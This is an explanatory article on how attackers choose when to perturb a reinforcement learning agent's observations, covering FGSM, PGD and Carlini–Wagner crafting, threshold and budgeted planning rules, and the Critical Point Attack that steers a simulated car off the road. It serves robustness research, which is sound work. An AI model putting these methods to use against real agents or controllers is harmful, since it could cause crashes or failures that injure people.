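# How attackers plan or learn when to perturb a reinforcement learning agent

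## What does it mean to attack a reinforcement learning agent at only a few moments?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Agents play video games, drive simulated cars and move robot arms. Most now choose their actions with a neural network, and a tiny, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can produce a badly wrong output. Researchers first noticed this weakness in image classifiers, but anyone who can tamper with an agent's observations can also use it to make the agent act badly. In 2017 researchers did this at every moment of a game, and in the same year others began to ask how few moments an attacker would need to tamper with, and which ones.

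The agent under attack is the *victim*. It has finished training, and its network stays fixed during the attack. The *attacker* is whoever alters the victim's observations, or the program that decides how to alter them.

### Pong as a decision problem

Much of this research uses the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth. In the Farama Foundation's *Pong*, a version for research, the victim controls the right paddle against a built-in opponent on the left. The victim observes a colour screen of 210 by 160 pixels and has six actions. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, checked each action by hand and found that some duplicate others, and that the only distinct effects are moving up, moving down and staying put.

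A *time step* is one cycle of observing, acting and receiving a reward. In Pong, the reward is the change in score, so it is +1 when the victim wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 on most steps. An *episode* is a whole game, and the *return* is the total reward over the episode. Many papers discount the return, so later rewards count for less.

The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process. Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026) defines it by five items: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state, the reward for that transition, and a discount factor between 0 and 1. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. A single Pong screen does not quite meet that condition, because it does not show which way the ball is moving. In *Playing Atari with Deep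 Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) therefore stacked the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, into one input. They also had the agent choose an action only every few frames and repeat it in between, so one wrong choice could last for several frames.

A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. The state value V(s) is the return the victim can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Sparse attacks exploit the fact that action values differ more at some moments than at others. Suppose the ball is about to reach the right-hand edge above the paddle. Going up saves the point and going down loses it, so the two action values differ greatly. When the ball is at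 the far side of the screen, they are almost equal because the victim has plenty of time to correct a mistake.

The experiments repeatedly attack two kinds of victim. A deep Q-network (DQN), designed by Mnih and colleagues, estimates the value of every action and takes the action with the highest estimate. An agent trained with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) outputs a probability for every action, and a separate component, the critic, estimates the state value.

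### How an attacker falsifies an observation

A *perturbation* is a change to one observation, usually small, that the attacker makes to alter the victim's action. If the true state at time step t is s and the perturbation is δ, the victim picks its action from s + δ, but the game continues from s. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized this setup as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, counts such perturbations among the most heavily studied attacks on reinforcement learning agents. Because the perturbation leaves the true state unchanged, it can do harm only by changing the victim's actions. If every action is equally good at some step, perturbing that step does not harm a victim without memory.

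The cheapest common way to craft δ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs a loss J, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from a given label y. The gradient of J with respect to the input x gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction:

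x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of the fast gradient sign method to the number of inputs. In a linear function with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the direction that raises the output changes the output by εmn, even if each shift is too small to see. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, and a stack of four Atari frames has 28,224. The method computes all the shifts in a single backward pass through the network.

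Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with smaller changes. After each step, it moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many random points near the same image and reached a similar loss each time. They took this as evidence that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Ten steps take roughly ten times as much computation as one. Both methods remain standard. For example, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used FGSM and ten-step PGD in *ARB4WM*, a benchmark for agents that learn an internal model of their environment.

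Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. FGSM and PGD look for the most harmful change within a fixed limit, whereas the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) method looks for the smallest change that yields a chosen wrong output. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and f drops to zero or below exactly when the network gives the wanted output. In the authors' preferred version, f is the highest score among all the other outputs minus the score of the wanted one. The constant c sets the balance. If it is too small the image hardly changes and the attack fails, and if it is too large the attack succeeds with a needlessly big change, so the method searches for a value in between. When they compared versions of f, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. That is a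 lot of computation to fit between two frames of a video game, and an attacker in a hurry has to stop much earlier.

C&W is a *targeted* method, in which the attacker chooses the output it wants, here the *target action*. An untargeted perturbation only has to change the original output. FGSM works either way, since subtracting the gradient of the loss for a target action makes the network more likely to choose that action. The distinction matters more in a game than in image classification, where any wrong label is an error. In Pong, an untargeted perturbation might swap "up" for a duplicate action, which has no effect on the game.

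All three methods, as described, need the victim's gradients, so they require *white-box* access, meaning the attacker knows the victim's network and weights. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) defines a *black-box* attacker as one who can only give the policy inputs and read its outputs. Some authors use the term for an attacker who knows less than that. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker never queries the victim and has only recordings of the task done safely, which it uses to build a stand-in for the victim.

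### From every step to some steps

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM at every time step of four Atari games, including Pong. A game has no correct label to push away from, so they used the action the policy rated highest, assuming that a well-trained policy is usually right. They tested agents trained with three different algorithms and averaged each result over ten episodes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases. When they instead let the attacker make large changes to a few pixels, the best perturbation at one moment in Pong was a fake ball, lower on the screen than the real one.

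They also tried the attack without the victim's weights, by training another policy on the same game and crafting the perturbations against that one. The attack did less damage when the attacker knew less about the victim, but in most games the damage was still considerable even when the two policies were trained with different algorithms.

One grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004 on this scale, so a perturbation of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step the image file can record. Huang and colleagues reasonably presented this as proof that no one could see the change. It also means that the attacker has to write directly into the numbers that enter the network, because a camera or a saved screenshot would round the perturbation away.

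Attacking every step is a natural first experiment, but it is demanding in practice. The attacker has to compute each perturbation before the victim acts. When describing the sparse attacks in ARB4WM, Zhang and colleagues pointed to limits on computation, communication bandwidth and opportunities to sense what the victim is observing. The attacker may also have access only some of the time. Qu and colleagues had in mind medical systems in which the delay between taking an image and acting on it gives an attacker time to tamper. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argued that an attacker who perturbs every observation is more likely to be caught. This is plausible, but they did not test any detectors.

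An attacker's *schedule* is the set of time steps that it perturbs. Its *budget* is the largest number of steps it may perturb in one episode, and its *attack rate* is the share of the episode's steps that it does perturb.

Kos and Song tried the simplest schedule, perturbing every tenth frame of Pong against an A3C victim, with FGSM and ε again at 0.001. This came to about 125 perturbations per episode and did not do much harm. They then let the victim's own critic decide. The attacker struck only when the estimated state value passed 1.4, the idea being to interfere when the victim was close to winning a point. That took about 120 perturbations per episode, nearly the same number, and was far more effective. The comparison is small, with one game, one training algorithm and one threshold, but it holds the number of perturbations almost constant, and so it isolates the effect of timing rather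 well. (A later paper, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attached the figure of 120 to the every-N-frames schedule. In the original it belongs to the value rule.)

In another experiment, Kos and Song computed a fresh perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. It cut the attacker's computation to a tenth, but the attack rate was still 100% because every frame was perturbed. The method would therefore help an attacker who is short of computing power, but not one who has only occasional access to the victim's input.

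### The strategically timed attack

Kos and Song's value rule is a *threshold rule*: it attacks whenever a score computed from the current step passes a preset value. The best-known rule of this type, and the usual baseline for later work, is the strategically timed attack of Lin and colleagues. Its score is the gap between the actions that the policy rates highest and lowest:

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a)

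Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all actions. The attacker perturbs when c(s) is at least β, a threshold set beforehand. For example, c(s) is 0.89 if the victim's most likely action is "up" at 0.90 and its least likely is "down" at 0.01, and it is 0 if all six actions are equally likely. In the paper's Pong example, a perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, did not change the reward, but one at step 84 changed "up" to "down" and made the victim miss the ball.

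A DQN has no action probabilities, so Lin and colleagues computed them from its action values with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each value and divides by the sum. The resulting scores are on a different scale. If one action is worth 1 and the other five are worth 0, c is only about 0.22, so a threshold that suits one victim may never trigger an attack on another. Duplicate actions also distort the score. An A3C victim that puts nearly all its probability on going up, but splits it evenly between two versions of "up", scores about 0.5 instead of nearly 1.

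Lin and colleagues separated *when* to attack from *how* to attack. The score determines the *timing decision*, which is whether to perturb or wait at each step. If the attacker perturbs, the C&W method crafts the perturbation, with the victim's lowest-rated action as the target. They stopped the optimiser as soon as the change was below 0.007, or just under two grey levels. Later work has mostly kept this separation and used the crafting methods described above. The number of perturbed steps a paper reports depends on both parts, since even a perfect schedule achieves little if the perturbation fails to change the action, and a stronger crafting method can make a mediocre schedule look good.

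They tested the attack on DQN and A3C victims in five Atari games, varying β to obtain a range of attack rates. Averaged over the games, perturbing 25% of the time steps lowered the return as much as perturbing all of them. Later papers set out to beat this result, since a quarter of an episode is still many steps. Kos and Song made 125 perturbations in a game of Pong by perturbing one frame in ten, which implies a game of about 1,250 steps, and a quarter of that is more than 300.

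Attackers can also choose frames by other scores. Qu and colleagues, for example, used the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the actions. Lin and colleagues also proposed the enchanting attack, which instead plans a sequence of actions to lure the victim into a chosen state.

### What a threshold rule leaves out

Sun and colleagues pointed out two practical drawbacks of the action-preference score. The attacker cannot fix the number of perturbed steps, because β controls it only indirectly. And the score requires a finite list of actions to compare, so it doesn't work on victims with continuous actions, such as a steering angle. The attacker also needs access to at least the victim's output probabilities to compute the score, while Kos and Song's rule requires access to the victim's critic, which plays no part in choosing actions after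 training.

The more serious problem is that the scores don't directly measure how much the victim can lose at a given step. A high state value means only that the victim expects to do well. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, for example, the value is high because the point is practically won, but no perturbation can change the outcome. Lin and colleagues' score is better in this respect because it compares actions. With an A3C victim, however, it compares the actions' probabilities, which measure how strongly the policy favours an action rather than how much return depends on the choice.

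When the victim is a DQN, the strategically timed attack partly accounts for later states, because an action value estimates the whole future return after one action. The gap between the best and worst values therefore reflects how much a single mistake reduces later return, so Sun and colleagues slightly overstated their objection that the attack considers only the current step and ignores the states that follow. But the gap assumes that the victim plays normally from the next step on. Two or three wrong moves in a row may carry the paddle too far away to get back in time, even if the victim could have recovered from any one of them, and scores based on single actions don't capture this combined effect. Perturbations can also have a delayed effect through a victim's memory. Zhang and colleagues found early perturbations especially harmful across the agents in ARB4WM, which carry an internal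 state from one step to the next.

A threshold rule also doesn't account for better moments later in the game. It compares only the current score with β, ignoring the scores of later steps and how much of the budget is left. For example, an attacker might be allowed only one perturbation in a game of Pong and set β at 0.8. As the ball comes towards the victim's paddle, the score reaches 0.81 and the attacker uses its perturbation. The paddle moves the wrong way for one time step and then corrects itself. Five steps later, the ball is at the edge of the screen and the score is 0.97. A perturbation at that point would have left the victim no time to recover.

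## What problem does the attacker solve when choosing its moments?

The attacker in the last example wasted its only perturbation because its rule could not compare the current step with later ones. To work out what it should have done, we need to state the whole problem, including the budget. Lin and colleagues did this in 2017 before turning to their threshold rule, and Sun and colleagues later used nearly the same formula.

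Take an episode of T time steps. Let k_t be 1 if the attacker perturbs step t and 0 if it waits, and let δ_t be the perturbation it would apply there. The attacker chooses every k_t and δ_t so as to

minimise E[ Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t) ], where the victim picks a_t after observing s_t + k_t δ_t,

subject to Σ k_t ≤ N.

Here E is the average over the chance events in the game and in the victim's choices, γ is the discount factor and N is the budget. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024), a paper on attacking driving policies, adds the condition that no perturbation may exceed a size ε. Without a limit like this, the attacker could show the victim anything on the steps it chose.

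This is a mixed-integer problem, because the k_t are whole numbers while the δ_t vary continuously. The attacker can use a gradient to adjust a perturbation, but not to choose when to attack, because there are no intermediate values between attacking and waiting. Lin and colleagues added that each observation depends on all the earlier ones, so the problem grows exponentially with the length of the episode. They therefore used the threshold rule as a heuristic substitute for an exact solution.

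Trying every schedule is impractical for all but the smallest budgets. With no limit on the number of perturbations, an episode of 400 steps has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible schedules. There are 79,800 ways to choose two steps out of 400, which a fast simulator could get through. There are about 83 billion ways to choose five, which would take more than two and a half years at a thousand simulated episodes per second. These counts cover only the timing. If each perturbation in Pong can push the victim into either of two wrong movements, five perturbations multiply the total by 32.

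Randomness in the environment is another reason the attacker needs a policy for deciding from the current state whether to perturb, rather than a fixed list of steps. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) describes a system that moves at random from one state to either of two others, with an adversary who may interfere only once. An adversary who sees which state comes up can interfere there, but one who has to commit in advance must guess.

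### The attacker's own decision process

The victim's network stays fixed during the attack, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. When the attacker feeds it s + δ, the victim outputs an action with some probability, and the game continues from the true state s. The attacker therefore faces its own Markov decision process. Its actions are to wait or to apply a particular perturbation, and its reward is the negative of the victim's.

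The state s alone is not enough, however, because it leaves out how many perturbations the attacker has left. Two attackers may face the same Pong screen, one with five perturbations in hand and one with none, and they don't have the same options. So the attacker's state has to be the pair (s, b), where b is the remaining budget. Let V_t(s, b) be the lowest expected return to which the attacker can hold the victim from step t onwards. It is the lesser of two values:

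wait: E[ r(s, a) + γ V_{t+1}(s′, b) ], where the victim picks a after observing s

attack: min over δ of E[ r(s, a) + γ V_{t+1}(s′, b − 1) ], where the victim picks a after observing s + δ

In both lines s′ is the next true state. When b is 0 the attacker can only wait, so V is the victim's ordinary state value. After the last step V is 0. The equation for V is a Bellman recursion, which defines the value of a state through the values of its successors. An attacker who knows the victim and the environment can therefore start at the end of the episode and work backwards, filling in a table with one entry for each combination of step, state and remaining budget. Adding b makes the table N + 1 times as large, so a budget of five takes six times the work of a budget of zero, and the attacker doesn't have to check the 83 billion schedules one by one.

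The recursion also shows what a correct threshold would look like. Suppose that the victim always takes the same action a in state s and that the attacker can change it to a′. Let Q_b(s, a) be the return that follows action a if the attacker then has b perturbations left and uses them as well as possible. Attacking is the better choice when

Q_{b−1}(s, a) − Q_{b−1}(s, a′) > Q_{b−1}(s, a) − Q_b(s, a).

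The left side is the damage that the wrong action does, and the right side is the value of saving the perturbation for later. A threshold rule makes a similar comparison but keeps the right side constant, whereas the correct cut-off changes with the state, the step and the remaining budget.

When only one perturbation remains, the left side is the gap between two of the victim's ordinary action values, so a DQN's raw action-value gap is about the right score and only the constant threshold is wrong. When more than one remains, the score is wrong too, because it doesn't account for later attacks.

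### Why the same state can call for opposite decisions

In an invented five-step episode, an unattacked victim earns 6 at step 1 and 4 at each later step, for a total of 22. An attack on step 1, 4 or 5 removes that step's reward and has no other effect. Steps 2 and 3 are like a sharp bend in a road. If the attacker causes a wrong turn at only one of them, the victim can correct itself and loses only 1. If the attacker causes a wrong turn at both, the car ends up in the ditch. The victim still earns 3 at step 2, but the episode then ends and it earns nothing from step 3 onwards.

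With a budget of one, the attacker should perturb step 1, which leaves a return of 16. With a budget of two, an attacker who ranks the steps by their single-step losses will perturb step 1, which reduces the return by 6, and step 4 or 5, which reduces it by another 4, leaving 12. It could do better by perturbing steps 2 and 3 instead, which leaves 6 + 3 = 9.

The recursion finds this by working backwards. From step 2 onwards, the victim can still collect 16 if the attacker has no perturbations left, 12 if it has one, and 3 if it has two or more. At step 1 the choice is then:

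| Perturbations left | Return if the attacker waits at step 1 | Return if it attacks step 1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + 12 = 18 | 0 + 16 = 16 | attack |
| 2 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 0 + 12 = 12 | wait |
| 3 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 0 + 3 = 3 | attack |

An attack on step 1 always does 6 points of damage. Saving the perturbation is worth 4 points if the attacker has one left, 9 if it has two, and nothing if it has three. The attacker should therefore attack with one or three left and save with two, even though the victim's state is the same in all three cases. No score that depends only on that state can get all three right.

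McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proved more generally that when an agent must never exceed a budget, a policy that ignores how much it has already used can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. This holds even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps, because the policy must either be too cautious or risk exceeding the budget. Adding the running total to the state removes the problem. Accordingly, Fan and colleagues and Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, give their trained attackers the remaining count as an input.

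Control theorists have found something similar to the bend in the road in physical systems. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker that jams a controller's commands instead of falsifying its observations, so the motor keeps repeating the last command it received. The paper cites earlier proofs that, for linear systems, a fixed number of jams does the most harm in one unbroken run. It extends this in a weaker form to controllers that calculate when to send the next command, by bounding how far the system can drift from its balance point. The bound grows by a constant factor with every jammed time step and shrinks whenever a command gets through, so for a given number of jams it is largest when they come in a row.

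That result concerns the bound, and the real drift may be much smaller. The theory gives a minimum of 9 jammed ticks before a crash for a linearised pendulum and 3 for a linearised cart balancing a pole. In the full simulations, against a standard linear controller, the attacker that Haroon and colleagues trained needed on average about 23 for the pendulum and 22 for the cart. It did jam in a single block, though, starting on the first tick of every episode.

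### A hard budget or a price for each attack

A designer can penalise the attacker for each perturbation instead of enforcing a budget. The attacker then minimises the victim's return plus a penalty λ times the number of perturbations. Ordinary reinforcement learning software can handle this without any change to the state, and the penalty makes sense when each perturbation uses up a resource, such as a jammer's battery power. But a designer who wants a particular number of perturbations has to find a value of λ that produces it, and there may not be one.

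In the five-step episode, the lowest returns the attacker can cause with zero, one, two and three attacks are 22, 16, 9 and 3. One attack is at least as good as none only if the penalty per attack, λ, is at most 6, and at least as good as two only if λ is at least 7, so no penalty makes exactly one attack the best choice. The attacker makes three attacks when λ is below 6, two when it is between 6 and 6.5, and none when it is above 6.5. One attack is never best because the second perturbation lowers the return by 7 points and the first by only 6. Every number of attacks can be optimal under some penalty only if each extra perturbation does less damage than the one before, which is not the case when attacks work in combination.

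In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found a related failure in problems with long-run averages. Their agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another. No fixed weighting of the three rewards can ensure that the agent learns to do this. They fix this by continually adjusting the weights according to how far the agent has fallen short, and by giving the policy the current weights as part of its state. The weights play a similar role to the remaining budget b, since both record how the episode has gone so far.

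A limit on the *average* number of attacks lets the attacker exceed that number in some episodes. Suppose the attacker in the five-step episode may average one attack per episode. It can toss a coin to choose between no attacks and two, for an average return of (22 + 9) / 2 = 15.5. This is lower than the 16 under a hard limit of one, but the attacker breaks that limit in half of all episodes. McMahan and Zhu proved that policies designed for an average limit can exceed a hard one by any amount, and that tightening the average limit until the policy meets the hard one can make the policy arbitrarily poor. Under a hard limit, there is always a best policy that doesn't use randomness. So if one paper reports an average of three attacks and another a maximum of three, their attackers were solving different problems.

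Haroon and colleagues penalized jamming and varied the penalty's weight across two orders of magnitude. They described this as "a Lagrangian traversal" of the budget, meaning that each weight corresponds to some limit on the number of jams. This slightly overstates the correspondence. Their penalty applies to the square of a running average of jam lengths, so it isn't fixed per jam, and even a fixed penalty can skip some budgets, as it does in the five-step episode.

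### Choosing moments from a stream

To use the recursion, the attacker must be able to calculate what will follow. But in *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021), the attacker knows nothing about future inputs except how many will arrive. Each input has a value, such as the loss that a perturbation would cause. The attacker must accept or reject each input as it arrives and can accept at most N.

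This is a form of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must hire or reject each one before seeing the next. For a single hire, the classic solution is to reject roughly the first 37% and then take the first candidate who beats all of them. Mladenovic and colleagues designed a strategy for several picks, called Virtual+. It lets the first part of the stream pass without attacking and keeps a list of the N highest values. It then attacks any input whose value is at least as high as the lowest on the list, updates the list, and stops when the budget runs out.

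They proved that for long streams the expected total value of its picks is at least 0.427 times the best possible total with a budget of two, 0.457 with three and 0.477 with four. A second theorem covers an attacker who sees only estimates of the values, for example from a substitute for the victim. If each of the N best inputs has a probability of at least p of also ranking in the top N by estimated value, the guarantee shrinks to p times the original figure. This theorem requires the estimates to be independent.

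The experiments used image classifiers, not reinforcement learning agents. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attacker crafted its perturbations with FGSM on a substitute model and had a budget of ten attacks. Images picked at random fooled ordinary classifiers 60.7% of the time. Images picked by Virtual+ fooled them 82.9% of the time, close to the 86.6% achieved by an attacker that knew the true values. The experimenters shuffled the images into random order.

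The theorems assume that scores arrive in random order. This assumption fails in Pong, where a step's score rises as the ball comes towards the paddle and falls once it bounces away. The failure may not be serious, since an attacker who watches a few rallies first would at least learn how high the scores go. A more serious problem is that the theorems treat each step's value as fixed and add the values up, so they guarantee a fraction of the largest sum of single-step values, which can be less than the most damage the attacker could do. In the five-step episode, the single-step values are 6, 1, 1, 4 and 4. Even an attacker who knew all of them in advance would pick step 1 and either step 4 or step 5, and take 10 points from the victim instead of the 13 available from attacking steps 2 and 3.

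For agents whose steps do interact, the secretary model also assumes the attacker knows too little. An attacker that can practise on other episodes beforehand can make irrevocable decisions in a live episode without spending the first third of it watching. Mladenovic and colleagues objected that the attacks of Lin and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues would not work on a live stream because they need several passes through the data. Researchers do tune or train these attacks that way, but an attacker could make those passes before the live episode starts.

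A more recent rule adjusts its threshold to the time and budget left. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, attack contextual bandits, learners that choose one option per round without affecting the situations they meet next. With b attacks and m rounds left, their attacker strikes if the current score is in the top b/m of the scores seen so far. With five attacks left, that means the top 5% when 100 rounds remain and the top half when ten remain. In terms of the recursion, the rule uses past scores to estimate the value of a saved perturbation. This is sensible when rounds don't influence one another, but the rule would still miss the bend in the road because each score covers only one round.

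### When planning gives the best attack

An attacker that knows the victim and the environment can do much better. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved that the best policy in the attacker's decision process is the best possible attack on the victim. They split each time step into four stages, so that the attacker can alter the state, the observation, the action or the reward in turn, and showed that an attack on observations alone is a special case.

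If the sets of states, observations and actions are finite, the attacker's process is only polynomially larger than the original environment, so standard planning methods find the best attack in polynomial time. An attacker who doesn't know the environment can learn the best attack from a polynomial number of samples. A separate theorem uses linear functions instead of a finite table and requires both the environment and the victim's policy to be linear.

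McMahan and colleagues tried this on a 10 by 10 grid with patches of lava. The victim had 20 steps to walk from one corner to the opposite one. It earned 1 for each step at the goal and lost 20 each time it entered lava. Without an attack, it scored 3. The attacker could interfere only in two outlying regions of the grid. Showing the victim false positions there lowered its score to −100, and overriding its actions lowered it to −160. This difference is expected, since false observations can affect the victim's actions only through a policy that the attacker can't change.

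Their attacker faced limits on where it could interfere but not on how often. Combining their result with McMahan and Zhu's adds a limit on how often. If each perturbation uses one unit, the attacker's problem becomes a decision process with a budget of N units that it must never exceed. Such problems are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method stays fast on every large case. They are hard because actions can use different amounts of the budget, so choosing among them is like packing items of different weights into a knapsack. When every perturbation uses exactly one unit, this difficulty disappears because the running total takes only N + 1 values.

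Mannor and colleagues had derived almost the same recursion eleven years earlier, for the defender's problem. They wanted to protect a decision maker against an environment that departs from its normal behaviour at most D times. Their test case was a shopkeeper who must decide how much stock to order, knowing that a rush of customers will empty the shelves on a few days. At each step, the decision maker chooses the best action on the assumption that the environment will then either behave normally or use up one of its deviations in the way that causes the most harm. They proved that backward induction solves this problem in time proportional to the number of steps and to D.

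Attacking a fixed victim is the special case in which the decision maker has no choices left to make. It is easier than the original problem because the victim keeps following the same policy, whereas the original decision maker notices each deviation and adapts. The theorem requires finite sets of states and actions and a known set of possible deviations at each state. Mannor and colleagues also proved that finding the best policy against an environment that fixes its deviations in advance is NP-hard, but this doesn't show that finding a fixed attack schedule for a given victim is hard.

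Most of these assumptions fail for a deep network that plays from pixels. The stack of four Atari frames has 28,224 pixels with 256 grey levels each, so the number of possible inputs has nearly 68,000 digits. Most of these inputs never occur in play, but those that do are still far too many for a table. The linear theorem doesn't apply, because a deep network is not a linear policy. The guarantee about learning from samples also fails, because it assumes the same finite or linear structure. A victim with memory is less of an obstacle in principle, since McMahan and colleagues handle it by adding the victim's history to the attacker's state, but this makes the table even larger.

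The attack line of the recursion also calls for the worst perturbation δ, which is hard to find. For a neural network, gradient methods such as PGD usually find a damaging perturbation but can't guarantee the most damaging one. Sun and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues before them, avoid this problem by planning over target actions and leaving the perturbation to a crafting method. If the victim has a few discrete actions and the crafting method can always produce the one requested, the attacker loses nothing by planning this way. If crafting sometimes fails, the failures most weaken plans that depend on two wrong moves in a row. In the five-step episode, a failure at step 3 reduces the damage from 13 points to 1.

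The recursion still defines the right answer for a deep network, but nobody can compute it exactly, so practical attackers approximate V. They can use a prediction model to look just a few steps ahead, as the Critical Point Attack of Sun and colleagues does, or train a second network to estimate how much damage the remaining perturbations can do.

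## How does an attacker plan ahead with a model of the environment?

An attacker that cannot solve the recursion for a whole episode can still work out what would happen over the next few time steps. Chess programs similarly search some moves ahead and then score the position they reach. The attacker needs a prediction model, which is a network that returns the next state for a given state and action, and a way to score the predicted states.

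### Luring the victim to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues proposed the enchanting attack alongside their threshold rule in 2017, and describe it as the first to plan in this way. The attacker chooses a target state, such as a self-driving car about to hit an obstacle, and a number of time steps H in which to bring the victim there. It first plans a sequence of actions that leads to the target, as if it could choose the victim's actions. It then uses the C&W method to craft a perturbation to make the victim take the first action in the plan. After the victim acts, the attacker makes a new plan from the resulting state, so it can correct course if a perturbation fails.

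The prediction model takes the current screen and a list of actions, and outputs the screen it expects after those actions. It learns from video of the game and needs no information about the victim. To find a good list of actions, the attacker draws 2,000 lists at random, predicts the final screen for each, and keeps the 400 whose predicted screens are closest to the target. It then adjusts the odds of drawing each action to make lists like those 400 more likely, and draws again. Each decision takes five rounds, or 10,000 predictions, after which the attacker adopts the best list.

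To avoid choosing target states by hand, Lin and colleagues ran the victim to some point in a game, saved the game, played H random actions and recorded the resulting screen as the target. They restored the saved game and attacked the victim from there. An attack succeeded if the final screen was within a set distance of the target screen, measured over all the pixels. They used ten starting points per game and values of H from 1 to 120. For H below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where several enemies move at random and the model's predictions were less accurate.

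Even without random enemies, a long prediction is harder than a short one because errors in each predicted state carry over to the next. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and one wrong step makes all later steps wrong, it will get three steps right 94% of the time but forty steps right only 45% of the time. Replanning reduces the errors because the attacker starts each new plan from a true state, but the end of every plan is still many steps from that state.

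The success rate is weak evidence that the attack is dangerous. The targets were states reached by random play, and most of them were probably harmless. Small objects also barely affect a distance computed over all pixels, so a Pong screen could count as close to the target even with the ball far from its target position. The paper gives no success rate for a victim that isn't attacked, which would sometimes end up near the target anyway when H is small.

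The enchanting attack doesn't reduce the number of perturbations either, because it perturbs every step until the victim reaches the target state. Sun and colleagues also used a prediction model and a search over action sequences, but they used them to choose when to perturb.

### The Critical Point Attack

Their Critical Point Attack has two settings: N, the number of consecutive steps it perturbs, and M, the number of steps it looks ahead. M must be at least as large as N. At each time step t, the attacker does the following:

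1. It predicts the undisturbed future. It feeds the current state to the victim's policy, gives the resulting action to the prediction model, and repeats this until it has a predicted state for step t+M.
2. It lists every possible sequence of N target actions.
3. For each sequence, it predicts another future, in which the victim takes the N target actions and then follows its own policy for the remaining M − N steps.
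4. It compares the end of each attacked future with the end of the undisturbed one.

For the comparison, the attacker uses a *divergence function* T, which someone has to write for each task and which measures how close a state is to failure. If s_{t+M} is the end of the undisturbed future and s′_{t+M} the end of an attacked one, the damage score is

|T(s′_{t+M}) − T(s_{t+M})|.

Sun and colleagues call this the Danger Awareness Metric. If it exceeds a threshold Δ, the attacker perturbs the next N observations with the C&W method, using one target action from the sequence at each step. Otherwise the attacker waits and repeats the procedure at step t+1.

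The Critical Point Attack scores a step by where the victim would end up, rather than by the victim's preferences, as the strategically timed attack does. When M is larger than N, the prediction includes the victim's attempt to recover, so a mistake that the victim can correct in time gets a low score. When N is two or more, the score reflects the combined effect of several wrong moves.

Planning this way requires a lot of knowledge. The attacker needs white-box access to the victim and has to run the victim's policy on predicted states. It also needs the prediction model, which Sun and colleagues trained on about 20 million frames from the victim's own training. The model predicts only one next state, so the attacker relies on a single guess about chance events.

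### One wrong turn in TORCS

The clearest example is TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The victim receives sensor readings, including its speed and its distance from the centre of the road, and chooses a steering angle between −1 and 1. Sun and colleagues trained the victim with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a method for continuous actions. They used the distance from the centre as T. They set N to 1 because one wrong action was enough to cause a collision, and M to 3 because the effect of a wrong action usually takes a few steps to show.

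At each time step the attacker tries 200 steering angles, spaced 0.01 apart. It needs three predictions for the undisturbed future and three for each angle, or 603 in all. In the paper's example, no angle passes the threshold at step 36, so the attacker waits. At step 64 it finds an angle that would carry the car far from the centre by step 67, and it perturbs the observation to make the victim steer that way. TORCS usually measures distance from the centre on a scale where 0 is the centre of the road and 1 is the edge. If the undisturbed car would be at 0.10 and the attacked car at 0.95, the damage score would be 0.85.

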